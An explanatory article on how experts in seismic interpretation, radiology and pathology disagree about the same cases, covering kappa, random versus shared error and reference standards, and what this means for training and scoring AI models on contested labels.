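# What expert disagreement in seismic interpretation, radiology and pathology shows about training AI on contested labels

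## Labels, readers and the two kinds of error

In supervised learning, developers train an AI system on examples to which they have attached the answer they want, called a label. They adjust the system step by step until its outputs come close to the labels. They also keep some labelled examples out of training and use them to score the finished model. The labels used for scoring often come from the same people as the labels used for training.

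For many tasks the labels come from experts, who often disagree about the same evidence. A label on which competent experts differ is a contested label. Such labels are common in the interpretive sciences, where the data are incomplete or indirect and experts have to apply concepts to say what the data show. Researchers in seismic interpretation, radiology and pathology have measured disagreement among experts for decades, and in some studies they could compare the experts' answers with answers that did not come from experts. These fields are therefore useful for studying what happens when a model learns from people who disagree.

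Expert opinion stands in for the truth mostly because the truth is expensive, slow or impossible to obtain. A borehole shows what the rock is, but only along one line and at great cost. A tumour may become obvious only years after the scan. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that a team with the true answer for every example would not need anyone to label the examples.

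The reference standard is the answer against which researchers score readers or models. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines it as the best available method for establishing the true state of what is being examined, and lists "ground truth" as a synonym. That synonym overstates the certainty of such a method. CLAIM, a checklist for reporting AI studies in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard" in its 2024 update, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. A reference standard can itself be an opinion. *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) describes how three experienced pathologists produced reference diagnoses for 336 breast cases by reading the cases separately, then meeting to discuss the ones on which they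 differed.

### What the reader has to decide

A reader is any expert who interprets an image, slide or text and gives a judgement on it.

A seismic section is a picture of a vertical slice through the ground. A survey crew sends sound waves down from the surface and records the echoes, which software turns into bands that mark changes in the rock. An interpreter traces the boundaries between layers (horizons) and the breaks along which layers have slipped (faults), then decides what kind of structure they form, such as rock that has been stretched or squeezed. The picture is often blurred or blank where the structure is complicated, and more than one geological interpretation can fit it.

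A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. It flattens overlapping tissue into one image, so a harmless overlap can look like a lump and dense tissue can hide a real one. The radiologist decides whether anything looks suspicious and whether the patient needs more tests.

A pathologist reading a biopsy looks at the cells themselves, in a thin, stained slice of tissue under a microscope, and must put them in a category such as benign, atypical (abnormal-looking but not cancer) or malignant. The categories have written criteria, but the cells often vary by degree.

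### Three causes of disagreement

Some errors are slips, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a spot that the same radiologist would have marked in the morning. A reader who slipped will give a different answer on a second look at the same case, so detecting slips requires asking the same reader twice. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, separate studies in which one observer repeats the assessment from studies in which different observers assess the same patients. Medical researchers traditionally do both. Language researchers rarely ask the same person again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported such a check.

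Other disagreements persist even when readers look again, because the readers use different concepts or draw the line in different places. In seismic interpretation, they often differ in their conceptual models, their ideas of what kind of thing the image shows, which guide what they see and mark. In pathology, they may differ only in their thresholds. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports that when nine pathologists graded the same slides of ductal carcinoma in situ, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts, some leaned towards lower grades and others towards higher ones. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes the same thing among blood specialists who classify bone marrow cells. In Gitau's account, when two of them disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different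 version of a standard that nobody has ever fully written down.

The case or the category itself can also be ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues separate cases where the instructions do not settle what the label should be from cases where the data, such as a blurred image, do not hold enough information for anyone to settle it. A clearer definition helps only with the first kind.

It is hard to tell from the labels alone how much each cause contributes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the most detailed attempt among doctors, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers to health questions met written criteria. Stable differences between physicians, such as strictness, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% mixes slips with differences over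 particular cases, which are hard to separate because most cases had only two graders. Missing context or unclear phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty did not change them, perhaps because doctors can agree that an answer handled an open question well. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and grading a chatbot's text is quite different from reading a slide.

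### Random error and shared error

For a model trained on the labels, the cause of an error matters less than whether other readers make the same one. Random error differs from reader to reader, and combining their opinions tends to cancel it. Combining opinions does not remove shared error, which many readers make on the same cases and in the same direction.

Suppose five interpreters estimate the depth of a layer that lies at 2,000 metres. They answer 2,010, 1,980, 2,030, 1,990 and 1,990. Every answer is wrong, but the average is exactly 2,000. Now suppose all five convert echo times into depths using the same wrong figure for the speed of sound in the rock, which adds 100 metres to every answer. The average becomes 2,100. Adding fifty more interpreters who use the same wrong figure would make the average more stable, but it would still be about 100 metres too deep.

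Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put this into a formula borrowed from psychology and survey research. In its simplest form, the label that reader *i* gives to case *j* on occasion *t* is

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true answer, βⱼ the error that comes from the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ the reader's stable tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ the noise of the moment. Averaging over *n* independent readers divides the variance of the momentary noise by *n*. The readers' tendencies cancel only so far as they point in different directions; if the whole panel is too strict, the average is too strict. The term βⱼ is the same for everyone and passes through the average untouched. (For labels that are classes and not numbers, the same terms shift the probability of a correct answer.)

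Chew and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to labels from four people, who had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. Differences between items were the largest source of error, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 for differences between people and 0.22 for differences between occasions. The errors therefore clustered on particular items, as they would if readers largely found the same items difficult. But the analysis counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, so it would have counted a mistake made by all four people as a correct answer.

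Some causes of disagreement can produce either random or shared errors. Slips are mostly random, but a wrong threshold leads to random errors on a panel with varied habits and shared errors on a panel whose members all trained in the same department. Readers of an ambiguous image may choose different interpretations, or they may all choose the most familiar one. If they all choose the same one, there is no disagreement to measure, although the label may well be wrong.

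### Reliability, validity and kappa

In measurement theory, labels are reliable if they stay the same when another reader, or the same reader later, judges the case again, and valid if they are correct. Studies of labelling mostly report reliability, because measuring it requires only a second reading.

The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects the agreement between readers for the agreement that chance would produce:

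κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would have it. Take 100 slides and two readers:

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Reader A: negative | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The readers agree on 40 + 30 of the 100 slides, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is how often they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own totals. Both would label 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the slides "positive" and 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 "negative", so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the readers' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. This version is Cohen's kappa; others define chance agreement a little differently.

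The formula for kappa does not include the correct diagnoses, so readers who make the same mistakes can still get a perfect score. Suppose 30 of 100 slides show cancer, and two pathologists both mistake a certain harmless growth for a malignant one. Each labels the 30 cancers and the same 20 harmless growths as malignant. Their observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 1, even though 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. A third pathologist who labels every slide correctly would agree with each of them on 80 slides, for a kappa of only 0.60. A project manager who removed the reader with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the only one who made no errors.

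Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical panel of five obstetricians who classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12. Kappa is 0.45 for the whole panel and 0.75 without the fifth doctor, which makes it tempting to discount that doctor's ratings. But we can't tell from the ratings whether the fifth doctor is overcautious or has noticed something the others miss.

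Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If two radiologists each flag 5 of 100 mammograms and never the same one, they still agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Comparing kappas between studies with different shares of diseased patients is therefore risky. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. For the five obstetricians, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.67.

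### Where an independent truth exists

Testing validity takes an independent truth, an answer fixed without the readers' judgement. Each field has some, and none has it for every case.

| Field | Independent truth | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic interpretation | A simulated model whose maker chose the geology; a borehole | Simulated rock may be simpler than real rock; a borehole samples one line |
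| Radiology | Tissue from a biopsy or operation; another type of scan; the patient's later course | Doctors seldom take tissue from patients whose scans look clear |
| Pathology | Later surgery; the patient's later course | Treatment changes the course, and the outcome may not answer the question put to the reader |

Tissue provides evidence independent of the radiologist's reading, but a pathologist has to interpret it, so a label that radiologists treat as truth can be contested among pathologists. Tissue is also not available for every case. In the mammography project that *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes, the reference standard was the consensus of two radiologists, supported by tissue only for the malignant cases. If both radiologists had missed the same cancer and nobody had taken a biopsy, the breast would have been labelled healthy.

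*Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that 93 of 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging used a definitive clinical standard, such as tissue or follow-up. Only five gave a reason for their choice of standard.

In pathology, the problem is more often that later findings concern a different question from the one the specialists were asked. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* covers 13 specialists who read ten difficult breast biopsies. In all ten cases, later surgery had found no cancer and no remaining atypia, and the next mammogram was normal. These results are good evidence that the patients had no cancer at the site, but they do not settle whether the cells in the original biopsy were atypical, which is what the specialists had to judge.

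This matters because training rewards a model for matching its labels, whatever produced them. A model that learns from a single expert's scans may "replicate the opinion of that expert radiologist in every instance", in the words of *The problem with the ‘truth’*. It can learn little from random slips, but it can learn an error that experts share, because that error follows a pattern. If the test labels come from readers with the same misconception, the model scores points for repeating it. The central question is therefore which errors a model learns from expert labels, and which disappear between the first reader's label and the test score.

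## How geologists differ on the same seismic image

To measure how often seismic interpreters are right, researchers can design a geological structure on a computer, calculate the echoes it would return and give the resulting image to geologists. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues did this with 412 geoscientists in *What do you think this is?* (2007). The first experiment to compare several geologists' interpretations of the same data, four years earlier, had only six participants, according to Bond's *Uncertainty in Structural Interpretation* (2015).

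### One image, 412 interpretations

In the invented structure, the ground first stretched, and rock on one side of a fault slid down while new sediment settled on top. Compression then pushed the rock back up the same fault, a reversal that geologists call inversion. The team designed the structure so that several realistic interpretations would fit the image.

In 2005 and 2006 the team handed out the image on A4 paper, with a questionnaire on the back, at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. A third of the participants had more than 15 years of experience, and 27% were students. Each drew one interpretation, which took about 20 minutes on average.

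The team then sorted the drawings by the kind of earth movement they implied. To limit their own bias, they relied on explicit evidence, such as layers offset across a fault, arrows showing which way the rock had moved, or written notes.

| Interpretation | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Unclear | 32% |
| Thrusting (compression pushes rock up and over its neighbour) | 26% |
| Inversion anywhere in the section (the correct answer) | 21% |
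| Salt or mud rising through the layers | 8% |
| Extension (stretching only) | 6% |
| Other, such as a reef | 5% |
| Strike-slip (rock slides sideways along the fault) | 2% |

Only 10% of participants drew the modelled form, with stretching and compression on a single structure. The others in the inversion group drew different forms, such as stretching on one fault and compression on another.

Bond and colleagues conclude that 79% of participants applied the wrong concept, but that figure includes the 32% whose concept the sorters could not identify. A safer reading is that 21% showed inversion, 47% showed another concept, and the rest are unknown. The figure for strike-slip is probably too low, because this sideways movement runs into and out of the page and no participant marked it.

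More people chose thrusting than inversion, the correct answer, so a simple vote among the identifiable answers would have picked the wrong structure. The mistake was reasonable because inversion ends with compression. Someone who drew only thrusting may have recognised the compression but missed the earlier part of the history.

Participants agreed more about which parts of the image mattered than about what those parts showed. The two main fault segments, where the signal was strong, were the focus of 69% and 68% of participants, but only 23% marked all three main fault strands. Almost as many, 62%, marked features in an area with almost no data. The model had a small branch of a fault there, but many participants drew rising salt or mud, or a column of escaping gas. Those often do cause blank patches in real seismic images, so the participants applied a sensible rule that failed in this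 case. Mistaking a fault for escaping gas could cost an oil company a lot of money, because gas is a direct sign of petroleum.

### Speciality, experience and technique

One might expect specialists to see their own speciality in the image. Bond and colleagues asked participants for their main field and compared each group of specialists with everyone else:

| Answer | Specialists in that setting who gave it | Other participants who gave it |
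|---|---|---|
| Thrusting | 29% | 27% |
| Inversion | 25% | 20% |
| Extension | 10% | 3% |
| Rising salt or mud | 13% | 7% |
| Strike-slip | 0% | 3% |

Most of the differences are in the expected direction, but they are small, and not all are statistically significant. Some of the groups were tiny. Only about eight participants (2%) named inversion as their main field, so the 25% in the table is about two people. People from other fields chose thrusting almost as often as thrust specialists did, so speciality cannot explain most of its popularity.

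Individual drawings can make the influence of speciality look stronger than it was. A doctoral student of salt tectonics drew layers domed up by salt, and a master's student of sequence stratigraphy, the study of how sediment layers build up, drew a reef. At one petroleum conference, two professionals with more than 15 years of experience marked the same two features near the top of the section as faults. The thrust specialist drew thrust faults and the extension specialist drew extensional ones, but neither feature was a fault in the model. Anyone comparing the two drawings would notice that the readers disagreed about the type of fault, but could easily miss that both were wrong to mark faults there.

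Participants with more than 15 years of experience were as likely as students to give an "incorrect" answer, with 76% of each group doing so. Bond and colleagues took this as a sign that the type of experience matters more than its length. But Bond told AAPG Explorer, in *Interpretation skills hone with experience*, that more experienced geoscientists were more willing to identify and label features such as faults, whether or not they were right.

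The number of techniques a person used made a much larger difference. The team distinguished five: drawing along features such as faults, tracing layers, drawing straight lines, adding arrows and labels, and sketching or writing an explanation. Inversion appeared in the interpretations of 13% of the 176 people who used one technique, 25% of the 202 who used two, 52% of the 31 who used three, and both people who used four. Bond and colleagues suggest that people who used more techniques had examined the image more thoroughly. The sorting rules could also explain this pattern. A participant who added arrows and notes gave the sorters more evidence, so a correct idea was more likely to be counted as correct. Someone who had inversion in mind but drew only a few straight lines would probably have been put in the "unclear" group.

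### How far the result carries

The test was harder than ordinary work. Interpreters normally know where their data come from and can consult boreholes and neighbouring sections. These participants had none of this information, and many asked where in the world the section was. They also could not check a first idea, for example by reversing the faulting to see whether the layers fit together. The team allowed only one answer, so someone undecided between inversion and thrusting could not record that doubt. Several solutions were geologically sound, but the team marked an answer "incorrect" if it did not match the modelled history. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often working interpreters are right.

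In labelling projects, readers often work quickly from a picture alone. For *CRACKS*, Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024) built a public set of fault labels on 400 seismic sections of the Dutch North Sea, for use in training AI systems. They told their expert, a geophysicist, to use only the images, so that the expert would have no advantage over the less experienced labellers. They note that in practice geophysicists also use borehole records and measurements of rock properties to mark difficult faults.

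Better evidence can change the answers a great deal. Bond, Johnson and Ellis, in *Structural model creation*, gave 19 geologists the structure from the 2007 experiment as 11 boreholes, with the rock units coloured in and the faults already identified. This time 69% found inversion. The boreholes may not explain all of the change, because the researchers had done part of the interpretation by identifying the faults. The participants were also different. All had signed up for a workshop on how structures evolve, and 26% had worked mainly on rocks deformed more than once. But 26% still chose thrusting, exactly as in 2007. The clearer evidence seems to have removed the vague and scattered answers but left the most common error as frequent as before, although 26% of 19 is only five people.

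### Where in the image disagreement concentrates

Interpreters disagree most where the image is least clear. In *Impact of seismic image quality on fault interpretation uncertainty*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues asked 196 people, from students to specialists with over 30 years of experience, to trace the main fault in a real image from the Gulf of Suez. Seventy of them saw a version whose vertical axis showed the travel time of the echoes, and the other 126 saw one converted to depth. The conversion stretched the picture, which cut its contrast to about a third and made the continuous bands 63% shorter on average, so the two groups saw the same data at different levels of image quality.

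In the clearer version, the middle half of the tracings lay within 523 metres of one another at a depth of about 4.5 kilometres, and within 1,234 metres at the bottom of the section. In the blurrier version, the middle half was twice as wide at the bottom. The outlying tracings there were about 15 kilometres apart, on a section 31 kilometres long.

People also drew the fault deeper on the worse image, to an average of 6.6 kilometres against 4.7 on the clearer one. Interpreters tend not to draw a fault through a strong, unbroken band, and the blurrier image had fewer of these. The stretching changed the image's shape as well as its quality, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of quality. Nobody knows exactly where the real fault runs, so the experiment could measure how much the tracings differed from each other but not how far they were from the real fault.

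Interpreters still disagree when they have more data. Schaaf and Bond (2019), in *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation*, analysed 78 final-year students' interpretations of the Gullfaks oil field in the northern North Sea. The students had a three-dimensional survey, a block of data that an interpreter can slice in many places, and records from 14 wells. The geology was fairly simple, a row of tilted blocks separated by faults. Even so, the standard deviation of where students placed the faults averaged between 384 and 791 metres, depending on the fault, and grew steadily with depth.

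Schaaf and Bond followed one fault from north to south to see how the spread of students' placements changed with image quality. In the north, strong echoes on both sides of the fault confined about 93% of the placements to the gap between them. Further south, where the echoes faded on one side, the standard deviation rose by 64%. Where noise covered both sides, it rose by 289%, and the students placed the fault almost anywhere within the noisy zone. Wells reduced disagreement about the depth of a rock layer in the clearer west of the field but not in the noisy east, perhaps because the students had spent more of their limited time on the west.

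Even in noisy areas, the students drew faults with familiar shapes and tended to continue them from clearer areas nearby. This is good geological practice, but it means that a label from a noisy area depends heavily on the interpreter's conceptual model, because the image contains little information there. The students were taking their first practical course in three-dimensional interpretation, and Schaaf and Bond expect experts to disagree less.

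People who label seismic images often know when they are unsure. Prabhushankar and colleagues asked those labeling the North Sea data to mark each fault as certain or uncertain. The geophysicist marked only 850 of 7,636 faults (11%) as certain. Eight graduate students who had worked with seismic data marked 24% of theirs as certain, and 26 novices trained by a five-minute video marked 48%. Because there was only one geophysicist, the low figure could reflect that person's caution. In their main experiments, Prabhushankar and colleagues counted both certain and uncertain marks as faults, so a model trained on those labels would have had no information about which faults the expert doubted.

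### Position and concept

Two interpreters can agree that a fault exists but draw it in different places, or draw the same line but disagree about what it is. Bond, Johnson and Ellis distinguish uncertainty about where faults and layers lie from uncertainty about what kind of structure they form. The 2007 paper calls the second kind conceptual uncertainty, the range of concepts geoscientists could apply to a single dataset, and argues that it can matter more than a fault's exact position.

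Interpretations of the same fault can differ slightly or widely in where they place it. *Quantifying fault interpretation uncertainties and their impact* compares two repeat interpretations of the same faults. Their estimates of how far the rock had moved differed by 5–15% on average for vertical movement and by 11–42% for horizontal movement. An interpreter's method can also affect the result. In *The impact of seismic interpretation methods on the analysis of faults*, Cunningham, Cardozo and colleagues (2021) mapped two faults in the Barents Sea several times. Marking the faults only every 400 metres gave inaccurate shapes, and marking them every 50 metres gave much more realistic ones. The two maps still led to broadly similar estimates of the petroleum in the small area Cunningham and colleagues tested, but they warn that the difference would matter across a whole field.

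More careful tracing is less likely to settle a disagreement over concept. The Gullfaks students drew 11 different layouts of how the faults connect. They differed mainly on whether one fault split into two branches, and which branch ended against the other. The most common layout differed from a published expert interpretation, which matched either the second or the fourth most common. The expert interpretation is also an opinion, so the mismatch does not prove that most of the students were wrong. The choice of layout still matters in practice because it determines how many separate compartments the faults cut the rock into, and so how oil or water can flow between them.

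Averaging several readers' interpretations tends to cancel random errors in position, but it fails when the readers have traced different features. In the north of the Gullfaks data, some students had followed a neighbouring fault by mistake. Averaging their lines with the others would put the fault in between, where neither group had seen one. When some readers see thrusting and others see extension, there is no sensible average. A standard deviation can hide this problem, because it is large both when readers are imprecise and when they have traced different features.

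Interpreters may also disagree because they use the image for different purposes. Prabhushankar and colleagues note that a geophysicist monitoring earthquakes looks for active faults, whereas one planning to store carbon dioxide underground looks for faults that seal. Each may leave out faults that the other would mark, without either misreading the image.

Most of this disagreement stays hidden in ordinary work because only one person interprets the data. In an interview with CSEG Recorder, *Recognize conceptual uncertainty and bias*, Bond said that interpreters usually make a single model and find it hard to move away from it, and recommended that several people interpret the same dataset. Prabhushankar and colleagues explain that marking faults takes too long for several experts to mark the same ones. Developers who train a model on one expert's labels therefore have only that expert's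 concept for each image, and cannot tell from the labels where a colleague would have chosen another.

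## How radiologists and pathologists differ on the same case

Pathology researchers can mail the same glass slide to one doctor after another, so they have collected dozens of independent readings of hundreds of real cases. Allison and colleagues describe the expert panel for one such project, on breast biopsies. Between 2011 and 2014, the project had 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnose 60 biopsies from a set of 240. They had one slide per biopsy and did not see one another's answers.

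The panel's three specialists, who supplied the reference standard, had agreed unanimously on 75% of the slides before they met to discuss the rest. The results appeared in 2015:

| Reference diagnosis | Readings by the 115 pathologists that matched it | Panel members' own first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 97% |
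| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The overall figure of 75.3% depends on the choice of cases. The researchers deliberately included many difficult ones, so atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice. The figures for each category are more informative. Pathologists almost always recognised invasive cancer, but when the panel had diagnosed atypia, 35% of their readings were less serious than the panel's and 17% were more serious. These differences affect patients because a diagnosis of atypia can lead to extra scans or preventive drugs. The panel members' own figures look better partly because they had helped set the reference diagnoses.

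The pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to differ from the panel. They matched the panel in 79% of the readings they felt confident about and in 60% of the others.

### The same pathologist, eight months later

A similar study of skin biopsies, known as M-Path, grew out of Joann Elmore's own biopsy, which received three different interpretations ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues tested 187 pathologists from ten US states on 240 biopsies of pigment-cell growths, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Between 36 and 39 pathologists read each slide.

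The pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms per slide. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes according to how much skin a surgeon should remove. A difference in vocabulary alone then no longer counted as disagreement. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again, in a different order and without knowing they had seen them before.

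| Class | Agreement with the expert panel | Agreement with another pathologist | Agreement with own earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole or mild atypia | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderate atypia | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III: severe atypia or melanoma in situ | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |

(The first column of percentages sorts slides by the panel's diagnosis, the other two by the pathologist's own first diagnosis.)

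Across all classes, two pathologists disagreed about 45% of the time, and a pathologist disagreed with their own earlier diagnosis 33% of the time. Much of the disagreement between pathologists therefore comes from each one's own inconsistency. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work that also found this inconsistency in breast pathology. When pathologists re-read their own cases after six months, they repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia.

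Inconsistency of this kind is mostly random error, which a larger panel would reduce. But the M-Path readings also tended to be lower than the panel's. On slides that the panel put in class II, 63% of the readings were class I and 13% were higher than class II. On class III slides, 54% of the readings were lower and 6% were higher. A vote among these pathologists would have labelled many of the panel's class II cases as harmless. Either the pathologists shared an error or the panel had set its threshold too low, and the slides alone cannot show which.

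In ordinary practice, about 83% of such biopsies are class I. Elmore and colleagues therefore estimate that an expert panel would confirm 83% of all diagnoses, but only 26% of those in class II, 35% in class III and 51% in class IV. A training set drawn from routine records could look reliable on average even though a panel would overturn most of its class II and class III labels.

### Eight experts on 792 suspected melanomas

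Disagreement also occurs among specialist pathologists and in test sets that aren't full of difficult cases. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) collected 792 suspicious skin growths as they came in at eight German university hospitals. Eight outside experts with a median of 34 years' experience then read digital slides of all of them, along with details such as the patient's age and the position of the growth. They classified each growth as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ (still confined to the top layer of skin), mole or "other".

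All eight experts agreed on 53.5% of the cases, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 cases that ended up labelled melanoma in situ. Among invasive melanomas, the panel failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 that were up to 1 millimetre thick, but on only 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

When there was no majority, the most experienced panel member decided. That person had diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any other member, and melanoma in situ less often. They decided 72 cases and labelled 37 of them invasive melanoma. So almost a fifth of the 199 "invasive" labels in the dataset depend on the member most inclined to give that label. Haggenmüller and colleagues offer the dataset to other researchers for work that includes AI.

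The panel's label differed from the local pathologist's diagnosis in 118 cases (14.9%). In 53 of these, the local pathologist had diagnosed invasive melanoma; the panel relabelled 27 as in situ, 15 as moles and 11 as something else. In 11 of the 118 cases, all eight experts agreed on a different diagnosis from the local pathologist's. Even then, the local pathologist was not necessarily wrong, because the experts saw only a slide with the standard stain, while a local pathologist could order additional stains that mark particular cell types.

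At one hospital, the local diagnosis differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, against 17.5–19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital requires two pathologists to agree on every melanoma, routinely uses additional stains on suspicious growths, and often examines them with a special microscope before surgery. Any of these practices, or an easier mix of patients, could explain the difference.

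### Mammograms with known outcomes

In breast screening, researchers can wait to see which women turn out to have cancer, and so count errors as well as disagreements. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008) tested 28 radiologists on the same 200 mammograms, from women whose cancer status was known. Individual radiologists flagged between 63% and 97% of the cancers, with an average of 84%, and correctly cleared between 34% and 85% of the women without cancer, with an average of 64%. Some of this variation reflects a trade-off, since radiologists who flag more mammograms catch more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. The test was also artificial, because about 15% of the readings were for women with cancer, whereas fewer than 1% of women at an ordinary screening have it.

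*Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (2024) covers more than 3 million real screening examinations in Sweden, England and Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram. In the analysis, a pair flags a mammogram if either radiologist does. In England, individual radiologists flagged 78.2% of cancers on average, and pairs flagged 83.0%.

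A single radiologist missed 21.8% of cancers, and both radiologists missed 17%, so when one missed a cancer, the other missed it too in nearly four cases out of five. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 5% of cancers (0.218 × 0.218).

False alarms overlapped less than missed cancers did. In Norway, individual radiologists flagged 5.1% of women without cancer, while at least one radiologist in a pair flagged 8.0%. If both had always flagged the same women, the second figure would also have been 5.1%. The increase implies that more than half of one radiologist's false alarms were cases the other had cleared. The figures for missed cancers come from a different country, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second opinion corrects false alarms better than missed cancers.

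Some of the shared misses were unavoidable because the cancer was invisible or had not yet developed. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Why we still miss breast cancers* that nearly half of missed cancers are visible on earlier images in hindsight, though seeing a cancer in hindsight is easier than spotting it the first time.

Some types of cancer are also harder for all readers to detect. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), 15 of 95 cancers were missed by at least one first reader. These included 6 of the 15 invasive lobular cancers, which can spread through the breast without forming a distinct lump, but only 7 of the 70 invasive ductal cancers, the most common type. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with errors depending on the case as well as the reader.

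Overall recall rates, the share of women whom radiologists call back for more tests, can hide disagreement over individual women. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) analyses the mammograms of 401,682 women in the English screening programme between 2012 and 2014. Two of 192 readers examined each woman's mammograms. Among women attending for the first time, the first reader recalled 9.57% and the second 8.86%, but after arbitration of the disputed cases the programme recalled only 7.52%. If the programme recalled every woman whom both readers wanted to recall, the readers must have disagreed on at least 3.4% of these women.

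### Four radiologists on the same lung scans

A mammogram reader mainly has to decide whether to recall the patient. The radiologists who labelled the LIDC-IDRI collection, a public set of 1,018 chest CT scans, had to find every nodule (a small, roundish spot in the lung), outline the larger ones and rate their features. According to *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, four radiologists first marked each scan independently, then each reviewed their own marks next to the anonymous marks of the other three and made a final decision. The organisers wanted to find as many nodules as possible without forcing a consensus, according to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*.

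The radiologists still disagreed after seeing one another's marks. *Lung cancer diagnosis using deep attention‐based multiple instance learning and radiomics* counts 2,669 "consensus" nodules in the collection, although the four radiologists did not have to agree on them. For *DEHA-Net*, a system that outlines nodules, the developers selected 893 nodules, about a third of that total, all at least 3 millimetres and marked by all four radiologists. Even on these, the four drew different outlines, so the developers used a 50% consensus rule to set the border.

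The radiologists also rated how likely each nodule was to be cancer, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious). *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules* examined one nodule from each of 100 selected scans. The most common rating was 3 ("indeterminate"), given to 46 nodules, and only 18 were rated 1 or 5.

AI developers often want a yes-or-no label, which a rating of 3 does not provide. *Efficient pulmonary nodules classification using radiomics and different artificial intelligence strategies* treated ratings of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. It used only 551 of the 1,018 scans because of indeterminate ratings, conflicting opinions and missing coordinates. The resulting dataset of 506 "benign" and 501 "malignant" nodules leaves out many of the nodules radiologists found hardest to judge.

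### Real classes or cuts across a continuum

In all these studies, experts agree most about clear cases and least about those in the middle. This is partly because readers can misplace a middle case in two directions but a case at the end of the scale in only one. If readers had a 10% chance of misplacing a case into each neighbouring class, they would be right 90% of the time at the ends and 80% in the middle. The gap in M-Path was much larger, with 72% and 92% agreement with the panel at the ends and 25–43% in between, so something else must also lower agreement in the middle classes.

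In mammography, the middle categories describe the radiologist's doubt. The patient either has cancer or does not, and the standard reporting scale, BI-RADS, expresses how suspicious the image looks. For the 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms, the share of readings that concerned women with cancer rose steadily with the level of suspicion:

| Radiologist's assessment | Readings that concerned women with cancer |
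|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 4% |
| Probably benign | 8% |
| Needs more images | 25% |
| Suspicious | 52% |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 89% |

A radiologist recalls a patient when their suspicion passes a certain threshold. Two radiologists can see the same faint shadow, consider it equally suspicious and still make different decisions because one is more cautious.

In pathology, atypia is itself the diagnosis, and it is less clear that its presence is a yes-or-no fact. According to CLP, David Rimm of Yale and a co-author wrote in a commentary on the 2015 breast study that "breast pathology is a biological continuum from normal to invasive cancer". They added that doctors still need categories to prescribe treatment.

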